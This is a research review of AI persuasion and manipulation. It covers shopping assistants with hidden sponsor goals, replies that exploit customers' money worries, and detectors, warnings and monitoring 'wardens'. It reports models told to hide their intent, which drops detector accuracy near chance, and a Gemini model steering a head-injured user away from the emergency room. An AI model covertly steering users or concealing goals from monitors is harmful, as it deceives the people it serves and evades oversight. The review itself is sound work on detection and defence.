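*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that an AI model arguing for conspiracy theories kept about a third of its effect on belief when researchers told it to say only true things. The model emphasised suggestive facts and left out context. In a simpler example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane tells them about recent crashes, all of which a fact-checker would confirm were real.

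People also find it hard to agree on what is misleading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders argued for assigned answers, some of them wrong. Judges found false statements in 51% of the AI persuaders' conversations and true but misleading ones in 37%. They agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category, with agreement of 0.36 and 0.44 on two measures where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

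In that study, conversations with misleading statements almost always contained false ones too, so a fact-checker could have flagged most of those conversations. But nobody had told the persuaders to avoid falsehoods, and an operator worried about fact-checkers could give them that instruction.

### The book-buying experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when a shopping assistant has a hidden goal. In two experiments, 2,012 American ebook readers chose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page and others chatted with one of five leading AI models. The researchers randomly made one in five of the books shown "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

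Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
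| Chat in which the AI promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat in which the AI promoted them but hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting with the AI instead of searching made little difference to how many people chose a sponsored book until the researchers told the AI to persuade. The share then nearly tripled. The AI was less effective when it hid its intent, but it still did much better than putting sponsored books first.

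Only 22.3% of people in the openly promotional chat reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. The published figures imply that about 10% of people in the neutral chat also reported bias. At those rates, if 1 in 10 assistants promoted products this way, only about 20% of people's suspicions would be right. That figure slightly understates people's judgement, because the neutral chat did put sponsored books first.

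The labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a reduction of about 12 points or none, and the labelled and unlabelled chats came from separate experiments a few weeks apart. Still, more than half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored without realising that the chatbot's advice about them was a sales pitch.

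The AI rarely invented facts. In the openly promotional chat, its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and nearly always more enthusiastic. It often added warnings about the other books or described them flatly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI did more to play down the alternatives, but the researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so the cause is uncertain.

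Participants could also take $1 instead of the book, and those who had been persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. Most people may have been content with a book they hadn't freely chosen, so a tool can't rely on dissatisfaction to detect persuasion.

People might be harder to steer in a real shop, or better at noticing when they are being steered. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and nobody was spending their own money. But a real advertiser could promote products that suit each customer, which might work better than promoting random ones.

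### What one conversation can show

A detector could identify from one of these chats that the assistant praised one book at length and criticized the rest. But an honest assistant would do the same if that book suited the reader best. To tell whether the recommendation is honest, the detector needs information from outside the conversation.

| What the detector looks for | What one conversation can show | What else it needs |
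|---|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | The wording itself | An agreed standard for what counts |
| False facts | The claim | A reliable source |
| Selectively chosen facts | Often nothing wrong | The facts or products left out |
| Use of personal data | Only details the assistant mentions | The user's profile, or replies to people with other profiles |
| A hidden goal | At most a lopsided comparison | The operator's instructions, or advice from an assistant without that goal |

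A tool with access to the full catalogue could search for books that match the reader's request and check whether the assistant ignored or undersold them. Comparing conversations from many customers would also help, because a real sponsor usually pays to promote particular products. If an assistant recommends the same thriller to people with very different tastes, sponsorship becomes a more likely explanation.

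Even the operator's instructions may not reveal every hidden goal. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example if its training rewards answers people approve of and people approve of confident answers even when they are wrong.

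## Can software spot manipulation in a conversation?

Software is best at spotting manipulation when it can look for something concrete, such as a product name or a demand for gift cards. Trained detectors can often recognise when an AI assistant uses a customer's worries to sell something, though they make too many mistakes to monitor every chat. They are much less reliable at detecting whether the business behind the assistant instructed it to do this.

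### Sales pitches that use a customer's worries

Jiang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the airline voucher, wanted to know whether someone who sees only the conversation could detect that kind of steering. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options, in areas such as health, housing and insurance, and collected 619,600 replies from 15 AI models.

For each choice, the researchers asked a model 20 times which option it would pick, with no instruction to favour either. If it clearly preferred one, such as the refund over the voucher, they told it to promote the other. An increase in recommendations for the voucher was therefore due to the instruction, not chance.

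The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue. An assistant with something to sell pushes harder with everyone, and it can also use a customer's wealth as a reason to buy, so the researchers measured how much the instruction increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage, then subtracted the increase for the matching customer. Across nine models with downloadable weights, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Having nobody to ask for advice made no difference.

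In one scenario, the hidden goal was to get a customer with a head injury to stay home instead of going to the emergency room. A Gemini model used the customer's anxiety as a reason to rest in a dark room and sleep it off.

The researchers set detectors three tasks. In the airline example, the first is to search all the replies for those that push the voucher by exploiting the customer's lack of money. The second is to separate that exploitation from ordinary sales talk, such as praise for the voucher's flexibility, in a set of replies that all push the voucher. The third is to work out whether the airline's instruction caused a push, since models sometimes recommend the voucher without being instructed to.

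Separating exploitation from sales talk was hardest. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A small language model trained on labelled examples was right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. Two commercial AI models without this training, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, averaged 62%, slightly worse than a simple program trained on word counts. Stronger models might do better, but the researchers didn't test any.

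The trained detector worked well on replies from AI models it had not been trained on, but less well on new kinds of customer weakness. When the researchers trained it on three of the four customer situations and tested it on the fourth, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four. Real customers also mention bereavement, illness and many other problems that the training data leaves out.

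The detector also did worse for the people who most need it. Among replies from the downloadable models, it missed 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers short of money, but only 10% of those aimed at customers who said money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because sympathetic and exploitative replies mention the customer's troubles in much the same words.

The researchers also tried a mix in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative. The best detector found 67% of them, and 65% of its alarms were correct. But half of the replies in that mix came from assistants with a goal to promote, which is probably a larger share than a customer would encounter. If 1% of replies were exploitative, only about 16% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

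This evidence covers only single replies to invented customers with two options, while real chats are longer and messier. Two AI models labelled the replies, and the researchers kept only those that both models labelled the same way, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. This kind of detector would also not flag an assistant that oversells a product without using the customer's situation.

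### Did the business tell the assistant to do it?

A regulator cares who is responsible for bad advice, and so might a customer deciding whether to trust the same assistant again, though a customer choosing between a voucher and a refund may not.

Detectors could usually identify persuasion that the operator had instructed, unless the instructions also told the assistant to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser. The table gives the detectors' AUROC on replies from commercial models that were not used in training.

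| What the operator told the assistant | Detector trained only on replies with no order to hide the goal | Detector trained on all four kinds of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Promote this option | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Promote it because it is company policy | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Promote it and earn points for success | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Promote it and hide the goal | 0.53 | 0.84 |

People were not much better than the software. Two annotators judged 50 pushes from assistants told to hide their goal. One got 56% right and the other got 66%. The detector with the narrower training got 58% right.

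The broader training helped mainly because it included replies with concealed goals. When the researchers left these out and tested on the downloadable models, the AUROC was only 0.60. Training on other disguises partly compensated for the missing examples. A detector trained on assistants that posed as a caring friend or stuck to plain facts reached 0.82 on the neutral adviser, a disguise absent from its training. Anyone running such a detector would need to keep collecting examples of new disguises.

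However, the downloadable models pushed the chosen option less often when told to hide that goal, in 26% of replies compared with 54% when simply told to promote it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up instead of guessing.

### Ads woven into an answer

Blockers can hide the current ads in ChatGPT because these are separate from the answer. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, studied ads that an AI model writes into the answer itself. (RAG systems look up documents before they reply.)

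The training data consisted of answers from AI search services such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Language models had inserted ads into about a third of these answers. The researchers then imitated an advertiser trying to avoid detection by having newer models insert ads into 1,904 answers. For the covert ads, they told the models to name the product but hide that they were promoting it, and to avoid giveaway openings such as "consider" and "for those".

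| Detector | Found, ads like those in training | Found, covert emotional ads from newer models | Found, covert factual ads from newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each word | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labels each word | 98.3% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, checks which words occur | 91.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% |

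ModernBERT is a language model that uses the whole answer to label each word as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, other ad text or none of these, so it can link a compliment to a particular product. The random forest only checks which words each sentence contains, so it fails when advertisers change their vocabulary. It can run on almost any phone, but Heineking and colleagues warn that some phones may not be able to run the better models.

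Judging by its published scores, ModernBERT wrongly flagged only about 10 of the 4,316 answers without ads, or 0.2%. If 1 in 100 answers contained a covert ad, about 80% of the answers it flagged would contain one.

Removing a covert ad is harder than noticing it. In ads from newer models, ModernBERT marked the exact boundaries of only about 70% of the names and other pieces of ad text, and about 30% of the pieces it marked were wrong. A blocker that relied on it would often leave part of an ad behind or cut part of the answer.

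Software may not detect a slant as well as it detects an inserted ad. An inserted ad adds a named product to an already complete answer, and the researchers who insert it know exactly which words to label. A slanted comparison, like those in the book-buying experiments, may contain no added text to find.

Advertisers may also start placing ads while the model is writing an answer, instead of inserting them into the finished text. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a system that does this in *AdSteer*. If the model begins to write a sponsor's name, the system raises the probability of the words or word parts that complete it. The answer still contains a brand name for a detector to find, but Heineking and colleagues did not test their detectors on ads made this way. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) describes training an ad writer and an ad detector against each other.

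### Scam warnings on phones

Scam detectors already run on many people's phones. Scams are easier to detect than biased advice, because a scammer eventually has to ask for something an honest stranger rarely wants, such as gift cards.

In Google Messages, an AI model on the phone checks texts from unknown senders for patterns typical of scams and warns the user. Google's Phone app can do the same during calls. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* states that the call feature is off by default and that the phone neither stores the audio nor sends it to Google. The feature never runs during calls with the user's contacts.

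Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that the message warnings have reached more than 20 countries. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the call warnings work on Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in four countries. *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026) describes an optional mode for messages that adds analysis on remote servers. Users who choose it give up some of the privacy of on-device checks.

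Independent evidence on how well the warnings work is limited and old. For Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024), a journalist tried the test version while a colleague phoned and played the scammer. The feature switched on only when the colleague hid his number. It gave no warning when he posed as a bank employee, demanded gift cards in return for a prize or asked for a transfer abroad. Google then supplied a script it was sure would trigger a warning, and it did so in one of two attempts.

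Google told the journalist that it preferred to warn people only when it was nearly certain, because they would learn to ignore frequent false alarms. The journalist accepts that the colleague did not play a scammer realistically enough. A few staged calls to a 2024 test version also can't show how well the current version works.

Google's own evidence doesn't show how many scams the warnings catch. *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek, 2025) cites a survey of 5,100 people in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the past week, but that may reflect better spam filtering. It also cites two comparisons of phones' security features, one of them a funded evaluation, and neither provides a detection rate.

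Sharma reports that another Google feature, which looks for callers impersonating someone in the user's contacts, has flagged more than a million suspected fake calls since June 2026. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many of the flagged calls were genuine and how many fakes the feature missed. Google's *Use Scam Detection* tells users that the call warnings can't catch every scam.

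Researchers publish error rates for their detectors, but not from everyday use. The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) found about 98% of scam conversations and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless ones, or 2.7%. At those rates, if 1 conversation in 100 were a scam, about 27% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The share may be lower in practice because the harmless conversations in the test did not resemble scams, and a genuine call from a bank's fraud department would be harder to classify.

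Detectors also struggle when a scam starts with an innocent question. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested existing tools on scam texts that people had posted on Reddit over five and a half years. VirusTotal, a service that checks links and files, and several language models systematically missed scams that ask for a reply, which may look harmless until the conversation develops.

A warning during a call has to come before the victim pays. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) shows that software can make useful predictions from speech before a call ends, but its English test calls were scripted and used synthetic voices. The study also didn't measure how soon the software reacted once the fraudulent part began. Realistic tests on people raise ethical problems. Participants in the *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) study were told in advance that a call might be fraudulent, which made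 them suspicious from the start.

Android also has a safeguard that works without judging the conversation. During calls with unknown contacts, it stops users from turning off Google Play Protect, and Google is now adding a block on developer options, a menu of advanced settings. These blocks work equally well against new and familiar scam scripts, but they can't stop someone from reading out a card number.

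### How far do people agree on what manipulation is?

Most detectors learn from examples that people or AI models have labelled, and researchers usually score them by how well they match human labels. If people disagree about the labels, the score is a less reliable measure of how well a detector spots manipulation.

Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, asked three people to assign one of 14 techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear, to each of 355 propaganda tweets about the war in Ukraine. All three chose the same technique for only 7.6% of the tweets, partly because many tweets used several techniques and the annotators had to pick the most important one.

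Annotators agree more when the question is simpler. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students judged whether dialogues contained manipulation. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusations, denial and feigned innocence. Annotators in *When Agents Persuade* (2026) only had to decide whether an article was propaganda. In Salvi and colleagues' book-buying chats, two people looked for narrowly defined sales tactics, such as telling the customer that a book is popular.

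| What people had to judge | Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an assistant used a specific sales tactic | 0.85 to 1.00 for three tactics | Salvi and colleagues |
| Whether an article is propaganda | 0.85 | *When Agents Persuade* |
| Whether a reply exploits what a customer disclosed | 0.69 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Whether a dialogue contains manipulation | 0.43 | *SELF-PERCEPT* |
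| Which of 3 broad groups of techniques a tweet uses | 0.21 | Sahitaj and colleagues |
| Which of 14 techniques a tweet uses | 0.12 | Sahitaj and colleagues |

The studies used different statistics and texts, so only the large differences between their results mean much. A tool has a firmer basis for flagging loaded language in an article than for warning users that someone is manipulating them.

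Agreement in the tweet study rose to about 0.6 when an AI model first marked suspicious phrases and suggested labels. This makes labelling faster and more consistent, but people may have followed the AI's suggestions even when they were wrong.

Classifiers have similar strengths and weaknesses. Those in *When Agents Persuade* were reliable for five of six techniques, including loaded language and appeals to fear. The researchers dropped the sixth technique, "casting doubt", because agreement on it was too low. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) asked several AI models to identify 23 techniques in synthetic texts. The models recognised appeals to authority or fear well, but several had F1 scores below 0.20 on red herrings, which distract from the subject. An F1 score reaches 1 only when a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. All of these models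 are now old, and newer ones may do better.

AI judges and people also disagree about conversations. In *CogManip* (2026), an AI judge and human annotators scored 1,680 dialogues for manipulation, and their scores correlated at 0.46. The paper treats this as strong support for the AI judge, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), people checked an AI scorer's findings about conversations between AI agents and rejected about a third of those it had labelled as manipulation. In some of the rejected cases, an agent had only reframed a point.

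*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that comes closer to an end-user tool. An animated dog sits beside a chat with an AI assistant and barks when a separate AI model detects one of five behaviours: flattery, brand bias, claims to human experiences, topics the user didn't ask about, and harmful advice. To test it, the researchers scripted these behaviours into conversations with 150 people. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the assistant's messages without seeing the script. Each confirmed 45 of 51 planted behaviours and flagged 2 of 99 neutral messages.

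The participants did far worse, and 80% of them flagged none of the planted messages. Software could help, but the prototype's definition of brand bias could easily fit honest advice too. It looks for several sentences about one option and only one about the other, or for clearly warmer adjectives. Another team, which built the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried to train a classifier for manipulative tactics and failed.

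### Browser extensions with manipulation scores

The browser extension Manipulation Index is meant to measure manipulation on web pages. Its developer, TrustInTheProcess, writes in *Manipulation Index* that it puts a gauge in the corner of every page, matches words and phrases associated with fear, urgency or division, and lets users see which ones it found. The extension's Firefox page listed two users and no reviews.

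Tornaci's Chrome extension, *AI Reality Filter*, gives any selected text a "Panic Score" from 0 to 100 and suggests a calmer version. Neither store page cites a test of the scores, and no published tests seem to exist. A user therefore can't know how often a score of 80 indicates manipulation, or what a low score rules out.

Both developers warn that their extensions analyse tone and don't check whether a message is true. A genuine flood warning could therefore score badly, while an assistant that gently recommends the voucher to a customer short of money might score well.

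## Does a warning protect people from AI persuasion?

Warning people that an AI is trying to change their minds can roughly halve the AI's effect on them, but a label that only identifies it as an AI makes no measurable difference. Warnings that appear during a conversation can also work, but they depend on a detector, and its false alarms also discourage people from taking good advice.

### Labels that identify the AI

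*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o. Each message supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and didn't mention an author to the rest.

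Reading the message raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase differed by 0.11 points between people who saw an AI label and people who saw no label, with a margin of error of nearly two points either way. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference. The researchers suggest that a logical, evidence-based message is credible whoever wrote it.

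A label makes no more difference in a live conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in the week before the EU began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, using the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both identifying the chatbot as AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction.

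At least 98% of these people realised they were talking to an AI even without the label, so it added little information. Gallegos and colleagues' label did add information, because only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, but it still had no effect. An AI label on the r/ChangeMyView comments might therefore have done little to make the arguments less persuasive, even if it had exposed the life stories as invented.

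### Warnings about how the AI behaves

Some warnings describe how a chatbot tends to behave. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another group's banner added that this harms relationships and well-being.

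Both banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But they did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been right, or more willing to apologise or make amends, though the margins of error leave room for a small benefit. The researchers worry that such labels could give a false sense of protection, because people who are warier of a chatbot may think they are resisting it.

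This may be because the banners didn't make people feel any less understood or validated. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users without believing that it is flattering them personally.

Warnings about personal data have had similarly limited effects. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a warning on political ads tailored to the viewer's personality, and the tailored ads still had a persuasive advantage. Wei and colleagues told their 24 participants before the third of four conversations that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils. People then rated it as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. The announcement always came at the same point, so tiredness may also have lowered the ratings.

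### Warnings about what the AI wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group a card with much more information. They told this group which position the chatbot would argue for, and that it had instructions to change the reader's opinion and to hide this aim. They also quoted the instructions on the card. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two.

These participants argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier and they didn't cut the chat short. The researchers can't tell which part of the card made the difference, because they tested it only as a whole.

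A card like this depends on the honesty of the business or campaign that runs the chatbot. They also have a reason to withhold it, since people who saw the card wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. A browser extension usually couldn't show the card on its own, because it can't read the chatbot's instructions.

It could, however, display the general warning that Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested on 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The warning explained that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy or another political topic with a chatbot that usually argued against their view.

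Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%. This was a modest reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side their chatbot would argue for. This made no significant difference, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a useful extra benefit.

A general warning worked against political persuasion but not for people discussing their own conflicts. One possible reason is that the political warning mentioned motives, while the banners about flattery described only a tendency to agree. People may also find it easier to discount an argument about housing than praise for their own behaviour. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

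A warning about motives isn't always enough either, since the one in the book-buying experiments by Salvi and colleagues made no significant difference.

People who are less persuaded also don't necessarily make better decisions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied on facts and evidence, so the card may have made people discount accurate information too. Every chatbot in both political studies was trying to persuade, so neither study can show how a warning would affect people's use of an honest assistant.

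### Naming tactics as they appear

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a test of much more detailed warnings. The 488 participants asked an AI model for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The model had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions.

About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the model's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the interface. From then on, a tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. When a participant opened the reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

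People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. DISARM users trusted the model's intentions much less, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by a smaller amount.

They confronted the model about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, disputed the content of its advice in 28%, and showed no resistance in about 40%. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

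Before writing each reply in DISARM, the model planned which tactic and hidden aim it would use, if any. The interface took its labels from that plan, so DISARM did not have to detect anything. A tool that someone installs to check a company's chatbot would have only the text of the conversation.

The researchers also tried to produce the labels from the text alone. Two of them annotated 100 replies by hand, and their agreement ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, where 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was only 0.010 to 0.106, so the researchers dropped this approach. The 78% reduction therefore shows what DISARM might achieve with an almost perfect detector, which nobody has yet.

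The experiment also can't show how much the detailed labels contributed. Orchinik and Rand's short warning worked well, so the first notice alone might have made people suspicious.

### Warnings from a real detector

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a real detector to test whether alerts from their barking dog change what people do. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with an assistant that tried to steer them ten times. Only the two groups with alerts saw the detector's results.

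| What participants received | Steered suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts did significantly better than no help. At one point the assistant promoted a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissable alerts. The groups, with 30 people each, were too small to show whether the briefings had a smaller benefit or whether making people write a reply was counterproductive.

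The alerts changed people's behavior without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. People who received alerts they could dismiss flagged few of the manipulative messages on their own, and afterwards they reported no more manipulation than people without help. A tool could therefore protect users who never learn to spot manipulation themselves.

The detector made many mistakes. Its labels matched the script on 92% of replies when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. In the group with dismissable alerts, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten planned steering attempts and wrongly flagged 4.1 of the 18 other replies. At that rate, a conversation of the same length with no steering would set off about six alerts.

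In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) used a warden, a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately advises the user when it suspects manipulation, but can't block or change the assistant's messages. The warden was an ordinary Gemini model with written instructions and was weaker than the model it monitored.

Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business plan, and decided which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two, it gave honest help.

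The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but only 19 points in the hiring scenario, where it was not statistically significant.

The warden may have succeeded where DISARM's classifier failed because its task was easier. It only had to detect that something was wrong and suggest what to do, while the classifier had to match a reply to one of 17 tactics. When the broker kept pushing the wrong fund, for example, the warden told one user to "stick to your calculations on Expected Value".

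That advice may matter more than the alarm. When Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the human participants with AI models, full messages reduced the success rate of hidden goals by 23 percentage points more than a bare risk alert did. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did, so the result may not hold for real users.

### When is a warden worth having?

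The warden also interfered with honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, it wrongly flagged a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, it reinforced some people's fear of the worst outcome and made good advice about average returns look suspicious.

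Some of these false alarms did little harm. When an honest coding assistant asked to read a folder, people with a warden often offered to upload the specific files instead. For the business plan, the warden moved people towards the better choice.

Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how many conversations are manipulative. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 are. The warden would prevent 3.5 manipulated decisions in those 10, but it would also cause people to miss about 85 good decisions in the other 990.

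The break-even point is the share of manipulative conversations at which the benefit equals the cost. Let *g* be the fall in manipulated decisions, *l* the fall in good decisions, and *r* how many times worse a manipulated decision is than a missed good one:

break-even share = *l* / (*rg* + *l*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, *r* is 1, and a warden like this one would be worth having only if more than 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6), or about 20%, of conversations were manipulative.

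The assumption that both mistakes are equally bad matters a lot. Handing a stranger access to every file on a computer, for example, is much worse than turning down a reasonable request. The table varies this assumption and adds results from the researchers' simulations. In those simulations, the warden prevented fewer manipulated decisions (22.3 points) and also prevented more good ones (14.8 points).

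| How bad a manipulated decision is, compared with a missed good one | Break-even share, human participants | Break-even share, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% | 57% |
| Equally bad | 20% | 40% |
| Twice as bad | 11% | 25% |
| 10 times as bad | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The 8.6-point loss is uncertain because each group had only about 120 honest conversations. The true figure could plausibly be close to zero or twice as high. Doubling it would raise the break-even point from 20% to 33%.

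The warden is more likely to help if users turn it on only when manipulation is more likely or would do more harm, such as when a seller's chatbot recommends a loan. Leaving it on all the time would require a much more accurate warden. If 1 conversation in 100 were manipulative and both mistakes were equally bad, the loss of good decisions would have to fall from 8.6 points to about 0.35.

The calculation leaves out the time people spend reading alerts and any effect on later conversations. It also wouldn't apply to stalkerware, where even a correct alert can put an abuse victim in danger.

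### Would the protection last?

Each of these experiments tested a warning in a single session, so none shows whether people would still pay attention after a month. Research on computer security suggests many would not. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite studies in which people got used to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slowed this.

Warnings could also make people distrust AI in general, including when it is right, though the evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning. In the DISARM experiment, general trust fell in both groups, but the researchers measured it after telling everyone that the model had manipulated them. Only the belief that AI assistants have users' interests at heart fell further among people who had used DISARM.

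Nearly all participants came from online panels that pay people to complete studies, and several studies excluded those who failed attention checks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their card on the screen for at least ten seconds, but ordinary users might click past it much sooner. Some participants may have reported smaller changes of opinion because they thought the researchers expected them to resist.

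In real life, someone who is warned can close the chat. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and the DISARM experiment required at least seven messages, so neither study could measure how many people would have left as soon as they learned the chatbot's purpose.

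## Who builds these tools, and can they be trusted?

Charities, universities, security companies and advertising businesses build protective tools. Most of these makers seem honest, but a few have collected or sold the data they promised to protect. Users can rarely check what a tool does with their data, and a tool that looks for spying or manipulation often needs the same access a spy would want.

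An extension that hides ads has to read and change the pages its user visits, including webmail and online banking. Chrome's newer rules let a blocker give the browser a list of addresses to block without seeing each request. That doesn't help a persuasion detector, which has to read what a customer wrote about money to judge whether an assistant is exploiting the customer's money worries.

### Avast and Urban VPN

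Avast sells antivirus software and offered browser extensions that it advertised as a way to block tracking cookies. In February 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had used both to collect people's browsing records, and that its subsidiary Jumpshot had sold those records to more than 100 other companies between 2014 and 2020. Levine, by then the FTC's director of consumer protection, said the products had "delivered the opposite" of the privacy Avast promised.

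Avast claimed to remove identifying details before selling browsing records. But according to the FTC, the records could still include a unique number for each browser, every website visited, the exact time and the user's city. A shop that bought them could use the exact time of an order to look for the customer's browser, then read the rest of that customer's browsing history. The Record reports that the advertising group Omnicom agreed to pay about $2 million a year for one feed of clicks.

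Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020. In 2024 it settled with the FTC, agreeing to pay $16.5 million and accept a ban on selling browsing data from its products for advertising. It disagreed with the allegations in a statement to CyberInsider. The FTC emailed about 3.7 million people who had bought the antivirus software and paid nearly $15.3 million to the 103,152 who filed valid claims, or about $148 each. These customers had paid for protection, so paying for a tool doesn't guarantee that its maker won't sell the user's data.

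Urban Cyber Security promises privacy to users of its free browser extension, Urban VPN Proxy. In July 2025 the company released a version that copied conversations with eight AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Koi, which sells software for vetting extensions, the extension inserted a script when the user opened an assistant's website. The script replaced the browser functions the page uses to send and receive data. Every message and reply then passed through the extension's code, which sent a copy to Urban Cyber Security's servers even when the VPN was off.

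Koi found the same code in three related products, including an ad blocker. Together, the Chrome and Edge versions had over 8 million users. Browsers update extensions automatically, so people who had installed the VPN earlier received the new code without doing anything.

The extension had an "AI protection" feature that warned users when they were about to give a chatbot personal data, such as an email address. Turning off the warnings did not stop the copying.

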